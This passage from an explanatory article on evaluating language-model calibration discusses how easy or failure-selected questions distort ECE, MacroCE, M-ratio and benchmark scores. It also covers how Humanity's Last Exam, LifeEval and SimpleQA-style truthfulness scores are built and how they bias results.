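Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong causes a different distortion. Suppose the weaker model is also perfectly calibrated, with 60% confidence in every answer, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 48% of the questions and both are wrong on 8%, so accuracy on the questions kept is 48 ÷ 56 ≈ 86%, higher than either model's accuracy on all the questions.

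| Control | ECE, 80% confidence and accuracy | ECE, 60% confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Same outcomes only | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |

Neither model has any calibration error, yet one control favors the stronger model and the other favors the weaker.

Reweighting also overcorrects in the 1,000-question test. The stronger model behaves the same as the weaker one on questions each finds easy, and likewise on questions each finds hard, so a fair control should give them equal scores. Reweighting the stronger model from 96.05% accuracy to the weaker one's 93.1% raises its ECE from 0.02 to 0.045, above the weaker model's 0.04. Part of the increase comes from the 950 easy questions, on which the stronger model had no calibration error before reweighting.

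Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with medical and social research, where researchers reweight patients or households so that treated and untreated groups have similar backgrounds. The analogy is weak because a patient's background comes before the treatment, while the model itself produces the correct answers. Yang and colleagues also state that the method assumes confidence keeps the same distribution among correct answers, and likewise among wrong ones, when accuracy changes. This assumption holds for a model that reports 80% confidence on every question, but it fails for one that lowers its confidence when the questions get harder, as a well-calibrated model should.

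### The forecaster's dilemma

Statisticians who study forecasting had already described this problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a simulation of two forecasters who both know the expected value of a quantity. One reports that value, and the other, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the accurate forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, it is 2.12 for the accurate forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist, so people who judge forecasters only after a disaster will favor those who always predict disaster.

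The same thing happens when a score gives some outcomes more weight instead of leaving the others out. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and they give the forecast that then scores best. For an answer with a true chance p of being correct, a weight v if it is correct and a weight w if it is wrong, the formula becomes

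best report = vp ÷ (vp + w(1 − p))

With p = 0.8 and the weights 0.75 and 2, the confidence that scores best is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%. A model could get a perfect score under reweighting only by claiming 60% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time.

The distortion is smaller when outcomes are easier to predict. With the same weights, the best probability to report for an answer with a 99% chance of being correct is 97.4%. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the extremist won only when the outcome was hard to predict.

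Grouping cases by the forecast itself, as a reliability diagram does, is safe because a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated within every such group. Grouping by anything known before the answer, such as the question's subject, does not reward misreporting either. The easy and hard groups in the 1,000-question test depend on the model's chance of being right, not on whether a particular answer was right, so scoring them separately does not create the dilemma.

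### Averaging over right and wrong answers separately

An earlier correction has the same weakness. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, wanted a score that would not change with accuracy and would not reward giving every answer a middling confidence. Their macro-averaged calibration error, MacroCE, gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, however rare the wrong ones are:

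MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence on correct answers + average confidence on wrong answers)

In the notation above, this is ½ × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀), so the score depends only on how much higher confidence is on correct answers than on wrong ones.

Adding easy questions has little effect on MacroCE. In the 1,000-question test, it is 0.42 for the weaker model and 0.43 for the stronger one, and two equally overconfident models should score about the same. Si and colleagues also resampled one system's answers so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct. Without recalibration, ECE changed a great deal while MacroCE stayed nearly the same.

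They tested several methods on a system that finds passages in Wikipedia and extracts an answer. One was their own, ConsCal, which compares five versions of the system saved during training. It gives 100% confidence if enough of them agree on the answer and 0% otherwise. These results are for questions from the Natural Questions set:

| Method | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.304 | 0.445 |
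| Same confidence for every answer | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.425 |
| ConsCal | 0.331 | 0.317 |

Giving every answer the same confidence produces the best ECE in the table. MacroCE exposes this trick by scoring any constant confidence at 0.5. But it gives the same score to a model that has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, cannot tell which of its answers are right, and says 80% every time. That is the most accurate confidence the model can give, yet MacroCE scores it no better than a model that says 10% or 100% every time.

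MacroCE also rewards exaggeration. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being correct and half have a 60% chance. Reporting these chances gives a MacroCE of 0.44. Reporting 100% and 0% instead improves it to 0.30, even though about 60% of the answers marked 0% are correct. A model gets the best score by reporting 100% for every answer whose chance of being correct is above its overall accuracy (here 75%) and 0% for every answer below it. ConsCal's confidences are all 0% or 100%, and a version with intermediate values did slightly worse on MacroCE, as expected.

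All-or-nothing confidence may still help people who only have to accept or reject an answer. Si and colleagues asked 20 people to judge 100 of the system's answers, with five people in each of four conditions. The participants' F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. This small experiment supports using MacroCE to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, but not to measure calibration. Si and colleagues also acknowledge that some applications need middling confidence.

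### What is left of the three ACE controls

Only the shared pool avoids the objection, because it counts every answer equally, whether right or wrong. A model therefore still gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true probabilities. If the two perfectly calibrated models above also assigned calibrated probabilities to each other's answers, both would have a shared-pool ECE of zero.

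The shared pool has other limits. It measures how well a model judges answers, including ones it would never have given, while a user usually wants to know how far to trust the model's own answers. A model's score also depends on which model it is paired with, because both models' answers go into the pool. Questions on which the two disagree get extra weight because they add two answers instead of one. The pooled items also may not be equally easy for both models. A stronger model may be nearly certain about more of them, and those answers dilute its ECE just as easy questions do. The 43 reversals under this control therefore show that rankings change when models judge the same answers, but not how much of the change is due to accuracy.

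Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, with the same-outcome comparison as a check and the shared pool as a diagnostic. They argue mainly that reweighting uses every question and, in 79% of cases, agrees with the same-outcome comparison about whether a ranking reverses. That agreement is weak support, because both controls select or weight answers by outcome and could be wrong together.

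Both are still useful for narrower purposes. Reweighting estimates what a model's ECE would be if its accuracy fell but its confidence stayed the same, which is a reasonable stress test for a model whose stated confidence is 95% on every question. The questions that both models got wrong show which model is more confident when both are mistaken. Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence and P(True) were often close to 100% on these shared mistakes, while self-consistency scores were lower.

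### Comparing confidence with what accuracy allows

Psychologists instead leave the answers as they are and estimate how well a person's confidence could have separated right from wrong answers, given how well that person did the task. The method comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart.

Suppose a model must say whether a sentence is positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive sentences positive (the hit rate) and 16% of the negative ones positive (the false-alarm rate). Its sensitivity, d′, is

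d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Here z is about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence on a single scale. The evidence is normally distributed for each kind of sentence, with the same spread for both and averages that lie d′ apart. The model answers "positive" if the evidence is above a threshold, and an ideal observer's confidence rises with the distance from that threshold. Mistakes mostly happen near the threshold, so they come with low confidence. When d′ is larger, the separation is better even though the observer uses the evidence in exactly the same way. For an ideal observer with no preference for either answer, the theory implies these values:

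| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

AUROC therefore favors the more accurate observer, even if both make perfect use of what they know. Psychologists correct for this by calculating **meta-d′**, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the **M-ratio**:

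M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is based on all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means that some of that evidence is lost. Every observer in the table has an M-ratio of 1.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used much, but never all, of the available evidence when rating their confidence.

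Over the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks but the M-ratio did not differ significantly, which suggests that the differences in AUROC came from how easy each task was. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. Within a single task, however, the two measures mostly ranked the models alike, so using the M-ratio instead of AUROC mattered less for choosing a model than for comparing tasks.

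The theory behind the M-ratio assumes that the two kinds of evidence have equal spread and that d′ is the same throughout the test. A test that mixes easy and hard questions violates the second assumption. Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has challenged the claim that the M-ratio is independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to give high confidence.

The method also requires a choice between two alternatives, but most questions put to language models are open-ended. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that extending the method to open-ended answers is not straightforward. Some researchers have applied the M-ratio anyway, by treating "correct" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, did this for Llama 3 8B on 3,000 trivia questions, with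 the model's weights stored in either a compressed or a 16-bit format. The M-ratio for questions about the arts was 0.61 in the compressed format, the lowest of four subjects, and 1.54 in the 16-bit format, the highest. AUROC ranked the four subjects in the same order in both formats. Every d′ value was below 0.9, and dividing by such small numbers makes the M-ratio unstable.

The July 2026 version of another paper by the same researcher rejects this use of the M-ratio, although an earlier version had relied on it. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that without a real choice between two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Their ratio is then close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 mostly reflect unequal spreads in the evidence. The paper instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty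 about whether its answer is right:

metacognitive information = information that confidence gives about correctness ÷ entropy of correctness

Entropy is the uncertainty about correctness before anyone sees the confidence. The measure is 0 if confidence is uninformative about correctness and 1 if every mistake can be identified from it. It doesn't assume normal distributions or reward misreporting. But like AUROC, it ignores calibration and rewards telling easy questions from hard ones.

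Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on TriviaQA. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported a perfect inverse relationship between a model's accuracy and how much its confidence revealed about whether its answers were correct. Most of that pattern came from the automatic grader, which often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli improved the grading, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, neither correlation is strong evidence about models in general.

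The measure was better at predicting how much a model gains by declining to answer when its confidence is low. The base version of Llama 3 had the most informative confidence, and its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% when it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Gemma 2 had the least informative confidence, and its accuracy rose less, from 62.7% to 80.1%, but a user who wanted the most correct answers would still choose it over the base version of Llama 3.

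## Test sets chosen to be hard, and over- and underconfidence

Some developers build tests by removing the questions that models can already answer. This leaves few easy questions to dilute the measured calibration error, but it distorts the score in the opposite direction, because even a model with well-founded confidence can look badly overconfident on the questions that remain.

### Questions that earlier models failed

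The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older exams. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they selected the questions.

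Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes. They had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Experts then reviewed those questions and chose the final set.

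GPT-4o got 2.7% of the final questions right, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 89 points. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, but they write that models with such low accuracy should recognize their uncertainty. Scale Labs goes further on its leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, calling the early results "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination" in every model tested.

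### Why a calibrated model looks overconfident

Suppose the model in the earlier test of 1,000 questions is now perfectly calibrated. It gives 99% confidence on the 900 easy questions and 40% on the 100 hard ones, and its accuracy matches. It gets 9 easy questions and 60 hard ones wrong. A developer keeps only those 69 questions and tests the model again. If it repeats its answers, its accuracy is zero and its average confidence is 48%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.48.

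Models don't always repeat their answers, and the size of the distortion depends on how often they do. Suppose a calibrated model gives the same confidence, q, to a large group of questions. Its chance of answering correctly, p, varies from question to question but averages q. If the developer keeps the questions that the model failed once, its expected accuracy on a second attempt is

accuracy after the filter = q − variance of p ÷ (1 − q)

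The last term is the overconfidence that the filter creates. For a model that gives 70% confidence, it can be anything from 0 to 70 points:

| Chance of a correct answer on each question | Accuracy after the filter | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 0 points |
| 95% on half, 45% on half | 49% | 21 points |
| 100% on seven in ten, 0% on the rest | 0% | 70 points |

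The models used to filter HLE seem close to the last row. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 got between 2.7% and 8.0% of the final questions right, so most of their failures were not bad luck.

The filter can also distort results for a model that wasn't used to choose the questions. Suppose a newer model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The filter keeps only the 400 questions that an older model fails. The newer model gets 240 of those right, or 60%, so it looks overconfident by 20 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the newer model would get about 320 of the 400 right and still look calibrated. Models share many of their mistakes, so some distortion is likely.

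This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and the ACE controls that select or reweight answers by outcome have the same problem. A forecaster who knew about the filter ought to lower its confidence, but the HLE prompt doesn't mention the filter and only asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence. A model that gives 70% may therefore be well calibrated given what it knows. The questions themselves do provide some hint of the filter, since one about the sesamoid bones of hummingbirds is plainly not an everyday question.

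### How much of the error the filter can explain

The filter can't explain all of the early models' overconfidence. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o1's confidence on HLE averaged 93%. At that level, a calibrated model gets 7 of every 100 answers wrong. Because o1 was one of the filtering models, it must have failed every exact-answer question that passed. Exact-answer questions make up 76% of the final set. If the share was similar among the 13,000, o1 made about 10,000 mistakes.

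A calibrated model with 93% confidence would make 10,000 mistakes in about 140,000 answers, twice the number of attempts that contributors made. So o1 would have been overconfident on the submitted questions even if it had answered all the rejected ones correctly. This rough calculation assumes that o1's confidence was about the same on the 13,000 questions as on the final set. It can't be used to judge overconfidence in ordinary use, because contributors were trying to write questions that models would fail.

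Mistakes in the answer key add to the apparent overconfidence. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps questions models fail tends to keep these too. After two rounds of checks on samples of 200 questions, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that gave every true answer with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15 points. A smaller problem is that the grader records 100% confidence whenever a model doesn't state its confidence.

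### The leaderboard and its exception

In November 2026, accuracies on the leaderboard ranged from 2.7% to 54.8%. The 22 models below 10% accuracy all had calibration errors between 69 and 89 points, while the models above 30% had reported errors from 20 to 57. The following table sums each model's accuracy and error as a rough guide to how confident it was. The names come from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Han and colleagues, and a version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* that used the leaderboard of 1 May 2026.

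| Leaderboard entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |

If a model is overconfident and states the same confidence on every answer, its accuracy and calibration error add up to that confidence. GPT-4o has the error it would get by always stating 92%, and the top entry has the error it would get by always stating 94%. The drop in calibration error from 89 to 39 could therefore come entirely from higher accuracy, with no improvement in how well the models judge their answers.

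The second-place model is the exception. It has practically the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same questions, but its error is 20 instead of 51. Neither the filter nor a difference in accuracy can explain that gap, so the two models must differ in how they assign confidence. A model can therefore get a fairly low error on a test selected for failure, though this doesn't show that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model with 46.5% accuracy would have an error of zero if it gave 46.5% confidence on every question.

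Han and colleagues ran a useful check on an earlier exception, OpenAI's o3, whose error of 34 was far below that of other models in April 2025. They replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100 and got an error of 36, which was not significantly different. The low error came mostly from o3 spreading its confidence almost evenly over the whole range. Confidence drawn at random in this way has a theoretical error of

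√(1/12 + (0.5 − accuracy)²)

The formula gives 29 points for an accuracy of 46.5%. For the four models that Han and colleagues tested, its values are 4 to 6 points higher than theirs, so random confidence would probably score in the mid-20s on the leaderboard, somewhat worse than an error of 20.

To see whether o3 was just cautious in general, Han and colleagues also gave the models the easy mathematics problems in GSM8K:

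| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | GSM8K error | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4 | 13.4% | 96% | 80 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3 | 18.1% | 77% | 57 |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 |

The model with the best calibration error on HLE has the worst on GSM8K. From GSM8K to HLE, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points, but its confidence fell by only 7. Testing on GSM8K alone would have made o1 look very well calibrated, while using only HLE would have missed o3's underconfidence on simple arithmetic. The prompt also affects calibration. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, even though o3 didn't give the explanation.

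The questions in HLE are also still changing. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated variant of HLE, that replaced some easy questions with harder ones. This has the opposite effect to dilution. In the original 1,000-question example, replacing 100 easy questions with hard ones would double the model's ECE from 0.04 to 0.08. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE as a legacy test and uses another version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. Calibration errors from different versions are not directly comparable because the questions differ.

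### The hard-easy effect

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect, people's tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested 12 language models and found that confidence minus accuracy was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones for every model, by 12 to 40 points. Their Claude model went from 2.5 points of underconfidence on standard tasks to 20 points of overconfidence on hard ones, and their GPT model went from 11 points of overconfidence to 37.

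The simplest explanation is regression to the mean, which Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu described in 1994. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so a change in difficulty moves accuracy more than it moves confidence. The effect can appear even in a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half. It recognizes which kind it is facing three times in four. When a question seems easy, the model is right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of the time, and it gives 80% confidence. When a question seems hard, it is right 60% of the time, and it gives 60%. Its calibration is perfect at both levels. If a researcher groups the same answers by their real difficulty, the result looks quite different:

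| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Hard half | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The same model would look overconfident on a test made only of the hard half of the questions and underconfident on a test made only of the easy half. Each result matters to someone who asks only that kind of question. But neither is evidence that the model misreports what it knows, since the model could do better only by telling hard questions from easy ones more reliably.

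How well models recognize difficulty therefore matters, and results so far are not encouraging. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Asking for confidence first and the answer in a separate prompt reduced overconfidence and made the models more sensitive to difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could pick out the hardest tasks, but below that level their difficulty ratings had little connection with their success. Adding irrelevant information did the most damage on tasks the models had rated as easy.

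### A test with known difficulty

Most studies of difficulty have to estimate it from people's opinions or from how often models fail, and using failure rates brings back the selection problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* avoids both methods with a question set, LifeEval. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

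US life tables give the exact chance that a guess will be right:

chance of success = sum over ages within the range of (chance of reaching that age × chance of dying at it)

A question's difficulty depends on how likely the best possible guess is to be right. If a man has already reached 80, a guess can easily fall within 20 years of his age at death. If the question gives only his sex and the guess must be within one year, even the best guess will usually miss. The researchers did not choose questions based on any model's failures, and using exact probabilities avoids the sampling noise that comes from counting right and wrong answers. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, but decided to use exact probabilities only afterward.

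In a test of 11 models, average confidence on the hardest questions, which had a range of one year, was 34.2%, while the real chance of success was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, which had a range of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the chance of success was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the chance of success rose by 82 percentage points but confidence rose by only 46.

The researchers measured each model's hard-easy effect as a slope. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence does not change with difficulty. A model gets a slope of 1 if its confidence does not change with difficulty and its guesses are close to the best possible.

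| Model or group | Success | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

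The reasoning models and chat models guessed almost equally well, so accuracy does not explain the difference in calibration. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance of success was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the chat models' result, because the prompt includes the range, which reveals much of the difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 gave nearly the same confidence whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty years of the correct answer.

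Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Using another model to check, the researchers found strong evidence of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 50.1% of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's. Without the suspicious answers, the average slopes were 0.20 and 0.73, almost the same as before. But only 35 to 45 answers were left for each of three reasoning models, and o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The best evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had 692 answers left and a slope of 0.18, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o on 706 answers.

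The 11 models also answered more ordinary test questions. On 86 logic questions from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with 86% confidence, while o3 was right 97% of the time with 82% confidence. The test was hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, so GPT-4o came out heavily overconfident and o3 underconfident. On reading questions from a college admission test, o3's ECE was 0.22 even though it got 98% right.

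### The dispute over choosing questions

By the 1980s many psychologists regarded overconfidence as a fixed flaw in human judgment. In 1982 Baruch Fischhoff reviewed attempts to remove it and found that rewards, warnings and clearer instructions had done little. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that the overconfidence came from the questions instead.

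Their theory starts from questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the figures looks for a clue, for example whether only one city has a team in the top football league. In West Germany in 1988 and 1989, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who has learned this from experience picks the city with the team and is 91% confident. If the researcher draws pairs of cities at random, 91% of these answers will be correct and the person will be well calibrated.

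Now suppose a quiz writer prefers surprising questions, and half of the chosen pairs are exceptions to the rule. The same person, reasoning the same way, is right 50% of the time and looks overconfident by 41 points. With fewer exceptions, the quiz gets easier and the overconfidence shrinks, which is the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted when overconfidence and the hard-easy effect would appear, disappear or reverse, and report that two experiments confirmed the predictions. The psychologist Peter Juslin and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge calibration on questions sampled as they occur in life.

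*How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) lists overconfidence among several supposed errors that disappear once researchers distinguish single cases from frequencies. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that people would answer a single-case question, such as "How sure are you of this answer?", differently from a frequency question, such as "How many of the last 50 did you get right?"

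The argument applies very well to HLE, whose contributors had a financial incentive to find questions that models get wrong. A score on HLE measures how a model behaves on questions chosen to be hard for models like it, so it can't show how overconfident the model is in general.

Selecting questions because models fail them can exaggerate overconfidence, but it isn't the only cause. In the regression example, the model is overconfident on the hard half even if the full set is a perfect sample of real questions. Language models are also overconfident on questions that nobody selected for that reason, such as the hardest ones in LifeEval and the language-specific facts that Jiang and colleagues used.

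Deciding what counts as a representative sample is also a problem. Gigerenzer and colleagues could use all large German cities, but a language model's users include schoolchildren and tax lawyers, and a representative sample of one group's questions would be biased for the other.

### When an easy test is the right one

The same argument supports easy tests in some cases. If 90% of the questions people ask a model are easy for it, a test with 90% easy questions represents average use correctly. The ECE of 0.04 in the original 1,000-question example then accurately measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. Replacing the test with HLE or giving hard questions half the weight would make the estimate less accurate. A later section explains how to reweight a test to match expected use.

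But people mainly need a confidence figure for questions the model is likely to get wrong. The model in the example makes 69 mistakes, 60 of them on the 100 hard questions. Suppose a user checks every answer with less than 85% confidence. The model gives 80% on the hard questions, so the user checks those and catches 60 mistakes. If the user sets the limit at 75% instead, the model's overconfidence leads the user to check nothing and miss all 69 mistakes. If the model had given 40% on the hard questions, matching its accuracy, the user would have caught the 60 mistakes with either limit.

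Models can fail often enough to matter even on questions that look easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 tasks that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and arranges them in groups of four similar tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but succeeded on all four tasks in a group only 85.8% of the time on average, which is about what four independent tries at those rates would give. The researchers looked for tasks on which a failure would be surprising, so the collection is not a sample of ordinary use. Still, someone who relies on a model for a series of simple tasks will meet a mistake fairly soon, and could not tell from an average confidence of 97% which answer to check.

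## How easy questions change truthfulness and hallucination scores

Many tests of factual reliability count the questions a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer, then combine the counts into a score without asking the model for its confidence. These scores measure truthfulness rather than honesty, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model was mistaken or knew better. Researchers usually call these wrong answers hallucinations. Adding easy questions improves most of these scores. It leaves the hallucination rate almost unchanged, but that score has other problems.

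### Correct, wrong and declined

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a grader that marks a response "correct" if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it does neither. A contradiction counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, one sample question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If a model names the right player, Wout Weghorst, and adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too but is not sure, the grader marks the response incorrect.

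With c correct answers, w wrong ones and d declined questions, the usual scores are:

share correct = c ÷ (c + w + d)

share correct of those attempted = c ÷ (c + w)

net score = 100 × (c − w) ÷ (c + w + d)

hallucination rate = w ÷ (w + d)

Suppose a model answers 200 of 500 questions correctly and 240 wrongly, and declines 60. A developer then adds easy questions, all of which the model gets right:

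| Score | 500 questions | With 500 easy ones added | With 4,500 easy ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| Share correct of those attempted | 45% | 74% | 95% |
| Net score | −8 | +46 | +89 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model makes the same 240 false statements in every column. The hallucination rate stays at 80% because it excludes correct answers. If the model were right on only 99% of the easy questions, the 4,500 extra questions would add 45 wrong answers, since a model rarely declines a question it finds easy, and the rate would rise slightly, to 83%.

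To keep easy questions out of SimpleQA, most of its 4,326 questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. As a result, GPT-4o scored below 40%. This avoids dilution, but it also selects questions for model failure, which causes the distortions described in the previous section.

### When a guess pays

A model graded only on the share of questions it answers correctly should never decline one, because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Kalai and others (2025) that this kind of grading is one reason hallucination persists. Most benchmarks reward guessing over declining, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training.

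The obvious remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer costs p points. A model with a chance q of being right expects q − p(1 − q) points from answering, so it should answer only if

q > p ÷ (1 + p)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. The net score uses a penalty of 1, so a guess breaks even when it has a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of 9 would raise that threshold to 90%.

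Raising the penalty does not remove the effect of easy questions. With a penalty of 9, the model in the table scores −392 on the original 500 questions and +51 after the developer adds 4,500 easy ones. The maximum score is still 100.

For some scores, easy questions also change which guesses improve the model's expected score. A guess does so only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, which the following table gives for each score. The table includes the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

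| Score | 500 questions | With 500 easy ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | any chance | any chance |
| Share correct of those attempted | 45% | 74% |
| F-score | 21% | 36% |
| Net score | 50% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | never | never |

Only the net score rewards a sensible amount of caution regardless of the other questions in the test. A model can get 100% on the share of attempted questions answered correctly by answering one question it is sure of and declining the rest. The hallucination rate, in the last row, is the oddest measure because it rises not only when the model gives a wrong answer but also when it correctly answers a question it would otherwise have declined, which removes a declined question from the denominator.

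A break-even point of 50% helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier test of 1,000 questions, the model gives 80% confidence on the 100 hard questions and gets 40% of them right. If it acts on that confidence, it answers them all and its net score is 86.2. With an accurate confidence of 40%, it would have declined them and scored 88.2. Overconfidence of 40 points lowers its net score by only 2 points because 90% of the questions are easy. On the hard questions alone, it would have lowered the score by 20 points. The hallucination rate changes far more, from 8% if the model declines the hard questions to 100% if it answers everything.

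### The AA-Omniscience results of 2025

AA-Omniscience is the best-known test to use the net score. The testing company Artificial Analysis published it in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, which an automated agent wrote from authoritative sources. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, so they tested each one on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

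The agent also rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. It rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the output of a copper mine at a certain copper price because the question had no clear answer.

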